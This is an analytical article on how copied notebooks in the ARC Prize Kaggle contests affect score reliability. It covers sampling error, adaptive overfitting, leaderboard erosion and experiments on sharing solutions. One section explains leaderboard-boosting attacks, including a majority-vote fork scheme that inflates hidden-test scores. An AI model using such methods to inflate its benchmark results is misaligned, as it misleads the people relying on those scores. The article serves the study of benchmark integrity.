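# Copied open-source solutions in AI prize contests and what they do to benchmark scores

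## How a Kaggle reasoning contest is scored, and what publishing a notebook changes

The ARC Prize is an annual contest in which entrants write programs to solve small visual puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, organizes it on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions. The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (ARC-AGI), a benchmark that AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Entrants must publish their programs to collect prize money. Other entrants can then rerun a published program, change a few lines, combine it with their own work and enter the result.

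*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden puzzles of the 2026 contest, while the best entry a year earlier scored 24%. How much such a rise shows about machine reasoning depends partly on what the entrants took from one another, which in turn depends on how Kaggle scores entries.

### A task and its score

Each ARC-AGI task consists of colored grids. The solver sees a few worked examples, typically two to five, each pairing an input grid with the correct output grid. It must then work out the unstated rule and produce the outputs for one or more test inputs. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a task in which colored rectangles with holes serve as a key, and each of the other shapes must take the color of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values,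 which people see as colors and programs read as digits. Each task has its own rule, so in principle nobody can prepare for a particular one, and solving it takes no language or factual knowledge. At least two members of the public solved each task in the hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2, the version in use since 2025.

A program submits two complete output grids for each test input. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, it earns one point if either grid matches the correct answer exactly and nothing otherwise. The second attempt lets a program try both answers when the examples fit two different rules. The score is the average over all test grids, so a program that solves one of a task's two test grids gets credit for that one. Of the tasks Chollet's team tested on people, 68% had one test grid and 29% had two. If the hidden tasks follow that mix, 120 of them contain about 160 test grids,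 and each grid changes the score by roughly 0.6 percentage points.

### Public, semi-private and private tasks

ARC-AGI-1 had 400 training tasks and 400 evaluation tasks that anyone could download, plus 100 private tasks for the contests. In mid-2024 the organizers added 100 semi-private tasks for testing commercial models. ARC-AGI-2 has public tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private tasks.

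The semi-private tasks are called that because the organizers have to send them to a company's servers to test its commercial model. ARC Prize requires those companies to agree to retain no data, but acknowledges in its testing policy that some leakage may occur over time. The private tasks, which determine the final ranking, are never sent to those companies, and only a small number of trusted parties have access to them.

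The sets also have to be equally hard for their scores to be comparable. In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks were generally easier than the private ones, so a program could score lower on the private tasks just because they were harder. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues sorted the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. Tasks that are equally hard for people may still differ in difficulty for a program, but a large gap between two sets is now much harder to attribute to task difficulty.

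### One submission from start to finish

In the classic Kaggle format, entrants download the whole test set without its answers and upload their predictions. Kaggle scores the predictions on two parts of the test set, shows only one of the scores while the contest runs, and does not tell entrants which items belong to which part (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). The ARC contests use a stricter format, the code competition. Entrants submit the program itself, as a notebook, and Kaggle substitutes the real test data only at submission. Kaggle does this to stop people from studying the test items, according to *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of a Packt handbook for Kaggle competitors.

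In the 2025 contest, Kaggle first runs the notebook to check that the code works. When the entrant submits it, which counts against a daily limit, Kaggle runs it again with the hidden tasks. (ARC Prize explains this double run in its starter kit for a sister contest on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark made of interactive games.) The notebook has four Nvidia L4 graphics processors and twelve hours for 240 tasks, an average of three minutes each. ARC Prize (2025) valued that computing time at about $50, or some 20 cents a task. The notebook has no internet connection, so it cannot call a commercial model such as GPT or Claude or send the puzzles to anyone. Any model it uses must be submitted with it.

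After the run, Kaggle posts the score on the 120 semi-private tasks to the public leaderboard, which everyone can see during the contest. The program also works on the 120 private tasks in the same session, but the entrant doesn't learn how it did on them. The entrant then edits the notebook and submits again, perhaps dozens of times over several months. Kaggle contests normally also make each team choose which submissions should count at the end. After the contest closes, Kaggle computes the private leaderboard from the private tasks, and this determines the final ranking. The change in ranks between the two leaderboards is known as the shake-up. According to *Upskill your org in ML/AI with Kaggle* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, 2024), a guide for contest hosts, this arrangement is meant to keep competitors from gaining anything by overfitting or by flooding the contest with submissions.

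### The publication rule

Most Kaggle contests release the private scores at the end, but for 2026, ARC Prize requires participants in all its tracks to open-source their solutions before they receive an official private score. It first imposed this condition in 2025. Entrants must put their own code and methods under a license such as CC0 or MIT-0, which lets anyone reuse the work without crediting its author. Third-party code needs at least an open-source license that permits public sharing. On the ARC-AGI-2 track, the organizers remove a team in line for a prize if it declines to publish.

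The organizers say they require openness to speed up progress toward open artificial general intelligence by "making cutting-edge solutions freely available to the entire research community". They treat private evaluation, publicity and prize money as privileges that entrants receive in exchange for openness. In 2024 the team with the highest score, MindsAI, kept its solution to itself and forfeited the prize. It already knew its score on the private tasks when it made that choice, whereas since 2025 teams have had to decide without knowing theirs.

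The rule takes effect after the deadline, so it cannot by itself explain copying during a contest. By then, entrants can already copy the winning notebooks of earlier years and whatever their rivals choose to share. Doerschuk-Tiberi advises hosts to supply a starter notebook and encourage sharing early. In 2026 the ARC-AGI-3 track also paid milestone prizes for open-source solutions while the contest was running. When ARC Prize (2026) announced the first of these, it told newcomers that the fastest way to start was to copy a template or one of the winning submissions and build on it.

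### What a published notebook gives away

A fork is a copy that someone resubmits, edited or not. The public baseline is the best score anyone can get by running published code unchanged. Once a strong notebook is out, a newcomer can reach that baseline in an afternoon. But "publishing the solution" can mean releasing quite different things.

Publishing a notebook releases at least a method. The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 contest, relied on test-time training, in which a model trains further on each test task's worked examples during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 winner, NVARC, built on that entry and added large amounts of synthetic data.

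Working code saves more labor than a description does. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a solver that uses no neural network and runs on all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes. That left most of the twelve hours free, so Case and Danger also ran NVARC's published system and combined the two solvers' answers in an ensemble. AlexNot alone had solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, and the ensemble scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. These figures come from different task sets, so they don't show how much AlexNot contributed. Measuring that would require NVARC's score alone on the same leaderboard.

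Code may be published with or without the trained weights, the numbers that a model has learned. The ARChitects (2025) acknowledged that they had not published their best 2024 model, which had reached 56.5% in a submission too late to count, and that it gave them a head start the following year. Anyone working from their published 2024 entry began with a weaker model. Training data can be just as valuable. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating more than 2.3 million synthetic ARC-style puzzles to train a fairly small language model. A rival who could download such a collection would not have to generate one.

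Publishing a notebook also reveals its settings. The notebook that took third place in the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone contained optional code for generating several candidate moves and choosing among them, but its best run had all of that code switched off. A rival who had the code but not the settings might have used many daily submissions to discover this.

Publishing a notebook doesn't reveal the hidden tasks, which its author has never seen. A person who forks it gets a method for attempting the puzzles, but no answers. However, authors choose their settings partly by watching the public leaderboard, so those settings contain a little information about the semi-private tasks, which is passed on to any fork.

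### Four effects and the claims they damage

People use contest scores to argue that a system has some ability, that one team is better than another, or that the field has advanced. People who complain about copied or "overfit" entries often conflate four effects that undermine these three claims to different degrees.

Contamination means that test items, or material that gives away their answers, reach a system before the test. Suppose a company's server kept the semi-private tasks after an evaluation, and a later model trained on them and their solutions. The model could then answer from memory, and its score would no longer show that it can work out an unfamiliar rule. Rankings would also be less reliable if only some competitors had that advantage. Forking a notebook during a contest does not cause contamination, because it does not expose the hidden tasks.

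When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC color codes, although the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colors. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show that the data included any hidden tasks, because the public tasks use the same codes.

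Adaptive overfitting comes from reusing a test, even without a leak. An entrant keeps whatever raises the score, and some of those gains are luck. For example, a team might submit the same program with twenty different random seeds and keep the best run. If that run got three extra grids right by chance, the team would gain nearly two points on the public leaderboard but should expect none of that gain on the private tasks. This mainly makes the ranking of teams less reliable, because two points can move a team many places in a close contest while hardly changing a judgment about what its system can do.

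A private leaderboard guards against this only while entrants get no feedback from its tasks. The ARC-AGI-1 organizers used the same 100 private tasks for running scores in four contests between 2020 and 2024, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants saw about 10,000 scores from them. Partly for this reason, the organizers moved the running scores to the semi-private tasks in the 2025 contest.

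Forks cause a different problem, leaderboard erosion. If 300 teams submit the same notebook and it scores 30%, each score is a fair measurement of the program, but the ranking among the 300 is close to meaningless, and a team that had a new idea and scored 29% sits below all of them. Scoring on the private tasks does not fix this, because the entries are still copies. Counting the teams that pass some threshold also overstates the field's progress, since 300 forks represent one advance. Milder versions occur near the top of the leaderboard. In the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone, second and third place went to similar agents built on the same official template and running the same model, Gemma-4-31B.

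Last, a method can fit one family of tasks very closely. A model trained on 2.3 million synthetic ARC-style puzzles may solve hidden ARC puzzles it has never seen, and its team may well deserve its rank. But it is doubtful that this shows the field has advanced in reasoning generally, because the same system may be useless on problems that aren't presented as colored grids. Copying can deepen the problem if each year's entrants start from the previous year's ARC-specific methods. The organizers evidently saw that accuracy alone would not show whether a method generalizes. In 2025, the judges of the separate paper prize scored "universality", meaning how well an approach carries over beyond the competition, as its own criterion.

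Chollet and colleagues argue that even a well-guarded benchmark becomes vulnerable in this way when its public and hidden tasks are too similar. They believe this is now happening to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, although they cannot say how much it adds to scores. They describe it as a new form of contamination, but it is better to distinguish it from memorization because the two need different remedies. A fresh set of hidden puzzles of the same type would expose a model that had memorized the old ones, but not one that had mastered the type.

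## What probability theory says about copies, reruns and small hidden tests

A hidden test of 120 tasks is a small sample, so chance moves scores by several points even if nobody copies anything. Copying changes how many attempts entrants get at a lucky score and, in some cases, how much they learn about the hidden tasks from each attempt.

### Sampling error

Imagine that the organizers picked the hidden tasks at random from a huge supply of similar puzzles, and that a program can solve a share p of that supply. Each hidden task is then a weighted coin flip with variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n tasks divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the sampling error, the typical distance between the score and p:

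√(p(1 − p) / n)

Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, report that NVARC had the best private score of 2025, at 24.03%. With p = 0.24 and n = 120 tasks, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 32%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 1,800 tasks.

Even this interval is a little too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 17% to 32%.

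Treating the roughly 160 test grids as separate coin flips would also be a mistake, because two grids from the same task share a rule, and a program that finds the rule will often get both right. It would understate the error, at 3.4 points. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for such clusters can more than triple the error on popular language-model tests. The correction is much smaller for ARC because each task has so few grids.

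Sampling error matters when comparing scores from two leaderboards. NVARC also reported 27.64% on hidden tasks in 2025, presumably the semi-private ones, which is 3.6 points above its private score. Scores on two random sets of 120 tasks would differ by at least that much about half the time, so the gap is not evidence of overfitting.

Comparing two programs on the same tasks is easier, because a hard set lowers both scores. Suppose two notebooks disagree on 12 of the 120 tasks, with one solving eight of those and the other solving four. The first leads by 3.3 points. The standard error of that lead is 2.9 points, about half of what it would be with separate test sets, but the lead could still easily be luck.

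Many published rankings depend on leads like that. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, compared the top ten entries of a Kaggle photo-rating contest in this paired way on 8,400 private items. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on a public language-model leaderboard and found that 391 of the gaps lacked statistical support.

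### One notebook, a hundred runs

Many notebooks also score differently from run to run on the same tasks, because they use random numbers to train or to sample answers. For example, a notebook might always solve 20 of the 120 tasks, solve another 20 half the time, and never solve the remaining 80. It would average 30 solved tasks, or 25%. Each of the 20 uncertain tasks contributes a variance of ¼, for a total of 5. The standard deviation between runs is therefore √5, or about 2.24 tasks, which is 1.9 percentage points.

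An entrant who forks this notebook and submits it unchanged ten times can expect a best score of 27.8%. With 100 independent reruns, the expected best is about 29.6% (29.7% under the usual normal approximation), nearly five points above the 25% expected from a single run, although the code has not improved. If the entrant runs the highest-scoring copy once more, its expected score is still 25%.

Real notebooks behave much like this one. Nguyen and Trinh made 189 runs on the semi-private tasks with several models, including a 4-billion-parameter model that NVARC released. When they reran that model with identical configurations, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The released model averaged 28.96%. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks and better use of the four processors raised the average to 33.06%. But someone who reran the released version 100 times could expect a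 best score of about 33.8%, which would rank above a typical run of the improved system on a public leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested this on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes. They submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The gap is within the margin of error of about 20 points either way, but a company still benefits from it if it can publish the better result and withdraw the other.

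Run-to-run spread and sampling error are different quantities, so measuring one does not give the other. If the organizers drew new tasks for every run of the example notebook, its scores would vary by 4.0 points. The choice of tasks alone would make them vary by 3.5 points, and the randomness of the run alone by 1.9 (the squares add). Averaging a thousand reruns on the same tasks would nearly eliminate the variation from the run but would not reduce the variation from the choice of tasks.

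Either the variation between runs or the sampling error from the choice of test items can be larger. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below half a point over three runs of one model. It warns against using these deviations to compare models, since every run faced the same items. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining a model with a different random seed moved its score about twice as much as sampling error on 1,000 items would suggest.

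Private tasks remove the reward for picking a lucky public run, but luck still affects the final ranking. If 300 teams each enter one run of the example notebook, their best private score will be about 30%, and around six of them will finish above a rival whose new program scores 29%.

### Entries that depend on earlier scores

As long as entrants fix their programs before anyone sees a score, a standard argument limits how far luck can go. Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of one score missing its true value by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of k scores does so cannot exceed the sum of k such chances, a step known as the union bound:

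Pr(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2nε²)

On 120 tasks, at 95% confidence, this gives a margin of ±12 points for one entry, ±19 for 100 entries and ±23 for 10,000. The margins are wide because the inequality assumes nothing about p, but they grow slowly with the number of entries, in proportion to √(log k / n) for k entries and n tasks. Blum and Hardt prove that no method of computing a leaderboard can beat that rate in the worst case.

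The argument fails when entrants look at a score before they choose the next entry. An entry kept because it did well on these tasks is no longer independent of them, and Hoeffding's inequality requires independence. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) repair the bound in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* by covering every program that the entrant might have submitted. A score on 120 all-or-nothing tasks can take 121 values, and each could lead to a different next entry, so there are up to 121⁹ possible tenth entries, more than five billion billion.

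The repaired bound allows an error of ±44 points after ten entries, compared with ±16 for ten entries fixed in advance. By the 51st entry the margin exceeds 100 points, so the bound no longer rules out any score. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, states more generally that with feedback, the possible error grows like √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n).

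Using a fresh test for every entry would restore the guarantee but require many more tasks. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the number needed. Under that formula, scoring 100 entries fixed in advance to within five points takes about 1,660 tasks, compared with about 166,000 if each entry gets a new test.

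An exact copy of a deterministic program gets the same score as the original, so it adds a row to the leaderboard but no information about the test. Rerunning a program that uses random numbers gives it another chance at a lucky score. Yang and Chen analyze intermediate cases, in which someone chooses a set of related variants in advance and publishes only the best. Depending on how similar the variants are, 27 of them need the same correction for luck as 5 to 19 independent ones.

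By contrast, when an entrant edits a fork and keeps the edit because the score rose, feedback from the hidden tasks gets into the code. Much of that feedback is noise. With a run-to-run spread of 1.94 points, a useless edit will raise the score about half the time, and nearly one time in four it will raise it by more than two points. An entrant would need about eight runs of each version for a true gain of two points to equal two standard errors.

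Reruns can expose that kind of mistake, but not an edit that happens to suit the test. Suppose an edit makes a deterministic program solve three more of the 120 hidden tasks but three fewer of every 120 other tasks. The program will get the same higher score on every rerun, and only testing it on new tasks would show that the edit didn't help.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

A bound can permit a large error even if nobody is able to produce one, but Moritz Hardt demonstrated in 2015 that producing one takes very little skill. His method, which Blum and Hardt call a boosting attack, uses a contest in which every answer is 0 or 1. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and answers each item by majority vote among them.

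Each surviving list is right slightly more often than a coin flip on the items that determine the public score, by an average of 0.6 percentage points if there are 4,000 items. But the lists make mostly unrelated errors, so a vote among hundreds of them adds up their small advantages. After 800 random submissions, the combined list should get close to 60% on the public leaderboard. The gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), as in the pessimistic bound.

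Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score rose steadily while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about half. Every submission except the last was random, so the attack uses the feedback in only one step.

An ARC entrant could not use this method directly, because a random grid is almost never right and the entrant does not see the hidden tasks. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. The paper's best attack on ImageNet, a test of 50,000 images with 1,000 possible labels, gained about 3 points from 5,000 submissions. But it first used a good model to narrow each image to its two most likely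 labels, which brings back the easy case where each answer is 0 or 1.

Published notebooks narrow the choices in the same way. Suppose two deterministic notebooks each use both permitted attempts on every task. Both solve the same 20 tasks, exactly one of them solves each of another 20, and neither solves the other 80. An entrant can write a fork that contains both and chooses between their answers by an arbitrary rule, such as one based on the number of colored cells in the input. Such a rule chooses correctly on about half of the 20 tasks that only one notebook solves, for a total score of about 25%. If the entrant submits 100 arbitrary rules, keeps those that beat 25% and combines them by majority vote, the final fork should choose correctly on about 18 of those 20 tasks and score about 32%. On new tasks of the same kind, it would fall back to about 25%.

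So on a test this small, voting raises the score more than picking the best of 100 reruns, and the gain remains when the entry is rerun. In practice, the notebooks would add noise of their own, and few people would write arbitrary rules on purpose. But an entrant could innocently do something similar by trying many ways to weight the solvers in an ensemble and keeping whatever scores well.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, ran such an attack on recorded results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission used a random rule to choose which of two real models answered each question, and the attacker learned a score only when it set a new record. After 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, the attacker combined the record-setting rules by majority vote. The combination ranked first on the reused questions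 but not on held-out ones in an average of 48.5% of trials, with rates from under 1% to 76% across the benchmarks. It never ranked first on the held-out questions. When the attacker also saw separate results for each type of task, the average rose to 95.2%. An ARC entrant receives only one overall score, which limits the damage.

### Why similar programs wear out a test more slowly

Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle contests, though the public leaderboards would be useless if ordinary entrants overfitted as efficiently as these attackers. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people mostly react to clear improvements, as their Ladder algorithm does when it releases scores. Mania and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that entrants submit similar programs.

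Two image classifiers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Among 66 classifiers tested on ImageNet, pairs agreed on 85% of the images on average, compared with the 62% expected from unrelated classifiers with the same accuracies. If one classifier's score is close to its true accuracy, the score of another that agrees with it on nearly every image can't be far off either. The ordinary union bound ignores this similarity and adds the full probability of error for every entry.

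Their bound splits the price in two. Let η be a level of agreement, and let N be the number of representative programs needed so that every entry agrees with suitable representatives on at least a share η of all tasks. (Each entry needs one representative that is at least as accurate and one that is at most as accurate, though a single program may serve as both.) For k entries fixed in advance,

Pr(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2N · exp(−nε²/2) + 2k · exp(−(nε/4) · ln(1 + ε/(4(1 − η))))

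The first term depends on the number of distinct groups of programs. The second depends on the number of entries, but it shrinks toward zero as η approaches 1, so exact copies add nothing beyond their group's contribution to the first term.

For ImageNet's 50,000 images, the ordinary bound guarantees with 95% probability that up to 257,397 classifiers will all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. A sharper numerical calculation that uses the classifiers' 85% agreement allows about four times as many. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, Mania and colleagues studied classifiers from an automated search, in which earlier results steer later choices. These agreed on about 97.5% of images, which allowed 10 to 12 times as many classifiers as the ordinary bound. But that multiplier assumes the classifiers were fixed in advance. For classifiers chosen adaptively, Mania and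 colleagues prove a weaker result, that similarity helps if a small number of representatives can cover every classifier the entrant might have tried.

The formula is of no use on 120 tasks. Even if a single representative covers all the forks, the first term alone gives a margin of about ±25 points, wider than the ±19 that the ordinary bound gives for 100 entries. Counting the tasks on which a fork and its parent differ gives a more useful limit. A deterministic fork that differs from its parent on only three hidden tasks can beat it by at most 2.5 points, however many people try edits of that size.

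Two programs that agree on 85% of tasks can still differ by as much as 15 points in accuracy, so a program that closely resembles another can still be a real improvement on it. A long line of forks can also end up far from the original, even if each fork is similar to the one before. If each generation changes the outcome on three tasks and people pass on only the versions that scored higher, ten generations can change the outcome on 30.

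### When copying speeds up the wear

When copies replace independent work, a hidden test loses reliability more slowly because luck produces fewer misleading records. If 300 unrelated programs each had a true accuracy of 25% and succeeded on different tasks, luck alone would lift the best score to about 37% on a test of 120 tasks. The best of 300 runs of the notebook that has 20 uncertain tasks would score about 30%, and 300 copies of a deterministic program would all get the same score.

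Copying makes scores on a hidden test unreliable sooner when entrants share their scores along with their code. A daily submission limit restricts a single team, but 100 teams that each try one edit of the same notebook collect 100 scores in a day. If they publish their variants and results, anyone can combine the edits that seemed to work. This is how the boosting attack works, even if nobody intends an attack. The 100 arbitrary rules that raised a score from 25% to 32% could have come from 100 people. Forking a notebook without publishing anything in return does much less harm, because each team then learns only from its own scores.

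This kind of overfitting can also go unnoticed. If most entrants build on the same notebook, and its settings happen to suit the semi-private tasks, their public scores will all be too high by a similar amount and will drop together on the private tasks. Their ranking may barely change, so a stable ranking does not show that the public scores were accurate.

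## Experiments on disclosing solutions before a contest ends

How much copying harms a contest depends on what entrants do once they can see one another's code. They may improve it, all settle on the same program, or decide that entering is no longer worth the effort. The effects of sharing are hard to isolate in ordinary contests because entrants choose whether to share. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to groups with different rules about sharing.

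### One contest under three rules

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) describes the experiment closest to a Kaggle contest, a two-week competition on the programming contest platform TopCoder. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write a program that quickly and accurately identifies the gene segments that make up a genetic sequence. Each submission had to process 100,000 sequences, and an automated test combined its accuracy and speed into one score.

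The contest attracted 733 TopCoder members, 44% of them professionals and the rest students. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by skill rating, divided the ranked list into consecutive trios, and randomly assigned one person from each trio to each of three groups. The groups therefore had similar skill levels and 244 or 245 people each. Participants did not know that the other groups had different rules.

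In the closed group, entrants saw each other's scores and ranks but no code until the contest ended, and talking to a competitor meant disqualification. In the open group, every submission immediately appeared in a list with its author and score, and anyone in the group could read its source code with one click. The mixed group followed the closed group's rules for the first week and the open group's rules for the second, when code from the first week also became visible.

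Each group had $1,000 in prizes per week. In the closed group, all of it went to the top five entrants, with $500 for first place. In the open group, the top five shared only half, so first place paid $250. The other half went to the people whose earlier code the top five had used, based on how much credit the top five gave them. Giving credit did not reduce an entrant's own prize.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
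|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score that the top tenth reached | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

### Less effort and a better winner

People did less work when rivals could see their code. About 19% of the closed group submitted at least one program, compared with 14% of the open group. Those who took part submitted 6.9 times on average in the closed group and 3.0 times in the open group. In a survey with a 60% response rate, participants reported working 14.1 hours in the closed group and 10.0 in the open group. Hours are probably a better measure of effort than submission counts, because someone in the open group could hold back a submission to keep rivals from seeing it, or skip a test that another entrant had already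 run.

The open group nevertheless produced the best program by a wide margin. Of its 33 entrants, 30 read other people's submissions, an average of 34 each, mostly in the first week. Luck is unlikely to explain the higher score, because the closed group made three times as many submissions and so had more chances to get lucky. The test also used 100,000 sequences, which leaves far less room for luck than a test of 120 puzzles.

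Most of the gain went to the entrants at the top. The median entrant did no better in the open group than in the closed one, although anyone in the open group could have resubmitted the leader's code. Half of the open group's entrants must have either stopped before the strong programs appeared or chosen not to use them.

To measure variety, three experts with PhDs checked all 654 submissions for ten programming techniques, and the researchers counted each combination of techniques as one approach. The open group tried 19 approaches and the closed group tried 27. This difference alone is weak evidence that sharing narrowed the search, because the open group also submitted much less. The open group tried about one approach for every five submissions, compared with one for every twelve in the closed group.

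The spread of submissions across approaches is better evidence. Boudreau and Lakhani calculated the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each approach's share of submissions. It was 0.149 in the open group and 0.099 in the closed group, equivalent to about seven and ten equally popular approaches. They also found that every submission in the open group used an approach from the better half, ranked by the highest score anyone achieved with it. But that ranking is somewhat circular, because the open group's own high scores helped determine it.

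Boudreau and Lakhani describe the result as a trade-off between incentives and reuse. People who must reveal unfinished work have less control over who profits from it, and therefore less reason to invest in it, but their rivals can start improving it at once. Early disclosure also steers people toward approaches that already score well, which saves effort on dead ends but means that fewer people try something unusual. In this contest, reuse raised the best score more than the lost effort and variety lowered it. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalizing from this result, because on another problem everyone might converge on an approach that cannot be improved much further.

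The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one group for each rule. Entrants in the open group influenced one another, so their 33 results are not 33 independent tests of openness, and one excellent early submission could have raised all the top scores. Boudreau and Lakhani ran the mixed group partly as a check, and it fell between the other two on entry, submissions, approaches and best score. This is only modest evidence that the rules mattered, because if they made no difference, the mixed group would still fall in the middle a third of the time on any one measure, and the four measures are related.

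Open-group entrants not only had to reveal their code but also competed for a first prize half as large, so the smaller prize may explain some of the lost effort. ARC contests differ from the experiment in that rivals who fork a notebook owe its author no share of their prizes, and the author can normally choose when to publish it.

### Sharing with everyone or with a few

Laboratory experiments use simpler problems, so researchers can repeat them with many groups. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts report 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional map for the spot with the highest payoff. On average, people who could see some of the others' results did better than people searching alone. Mason and Watts also varied whose results each person could see, and groups did better when news of a good spot could reach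 everyone in a few steps.

*Social Learning Strategies in a Networked Group* (Wisdom, Song and Goldstone, 2013) also found that individuals and groups that imitated more scored higher. Participants assembled teams of Pokémon-like creatures, some of which gained or lost points when paired with certain others. This is only a correlation, and groups that happened to find a good team early would also have had more worth copying. But when the researchers hid the scores of other players' teams, people searched more widely and more randomly, and the quality of their search fell.

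Two other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), 144 students combined ingredients into a remedy for a virtual virus. Certain combinations yielded a new ingredient, which made better remedies possible. There were two lines of discovery, and a group had to combine the results of both to get past the third step.

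The students worked in groups of six and had 72 tries each. In 12 groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies. The other 12 groups were each split into three isolated pairs for the first 36 tries, after which members took turns briefly visiting another pair. Seven of the 12 split groups completed both lines. None of the fully connected groups did, although they were ahead early on. They typically produced their best remedy after about 35 tries and then got stuck, because everyone had followed the same line and starting on the other one meant lower scores for a while.

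Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested the idea on 180 people with training in statistics, a group much like Kaggle entrants. Participants chose which variables to include in a predictive model. One of the problems had 14 candidate variables and therefore 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable or copy someone else's model.

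The experiment paired eight contests in which participants saw the four best models in their group, much as on a leaderboard, with eight in which they saw only the models of four fixed neighbors, so a good model spread slowly. The leaderboard groups were ahead after the first round, in which 64% of their members copied the best available model. By the end, the neighbor groups had found the better model in all eight pairs. If the two arrangements were equally good, one or the other would win all eight pairs in only about 1 in 128 such experiments. The neighbor groups found the best possible model in four of their eight contests, and the leaderboard groups never found it.

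This experiment also helps show whether openness narrows the search or people just try fewer things because they work less, which the TopCoder contest left unclear. Everyone had the same number of rounds, and members of both kinds of group spent the same share of them trying something new, but the neighbor groups still discovered 36% more distinct models. Copying the leader had left most members of the leaderboard groups with the same model, so their experiments overlapped.

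But the design probably exaggerates the danger, because participants could change only one variable at a time, copying replaced their whole model, and the software rejected any change that lowered the score. A Kaggle entrant can keep an old notebook, borrow one part of a rival's, or accept a worse score for a month while developing something new.

### Why the experiments disagree

These studies disagree about whether good solutions should reach everyone quickly. They don't contradict each other on whether sharing beats complete secrecy, because Derex and Boyd, like Brackbill and Centola, compared more sharing with less and had no groups in which people worked entirely alone.

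The results differ partly because the problems differ. Derex and Boyd point out that in Mason and Watts's game, a player could move to any spot on the map at any time, so a group stuck on a mediocre spot could escape in one move. In the remedy game, rebuilding an abandoned line of work took many steps. An earlier experiment, *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, produced both results with a single task, in which people guessed numbers and received scores. When scores rose steadily toward one best number, groups found it fastest if everyone saw all the guesses. When groups could also get stuck on good but inferior numbers, the fastest had a "small-world" network, in which people are linked mostly to neighbors, with a few long-distance connections.

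The effect of sharing also depends on whom people copy. Barkoczi and Galesic simulated ten networks in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016). Well-connected groups did better when members copied the most common solution, and poorly connected groups did better when members copied the best performer. A public leaderboard encourages people to copy the best performer, the case in which fast sharing did worse. In a more recent model, *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), groups whose members only copied often did worse than people working alone, but close connections helped when members combined different skills to find solutions none could reach alone. These simulations show how the conflicting results could both be right, but they don't establish which mechanism was at work in the experiments.

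Building ARC solvers seems to partly resemble both kinds of problem. Switching to a leading notebook is as easy as moving across a map, but each year's winner may also depend on years of earlier work. An ensemble gains most from solvers that succeed on different tasks, so if everyone forks the leading neural network, nobody may be developing a different kind of solver to complement it.

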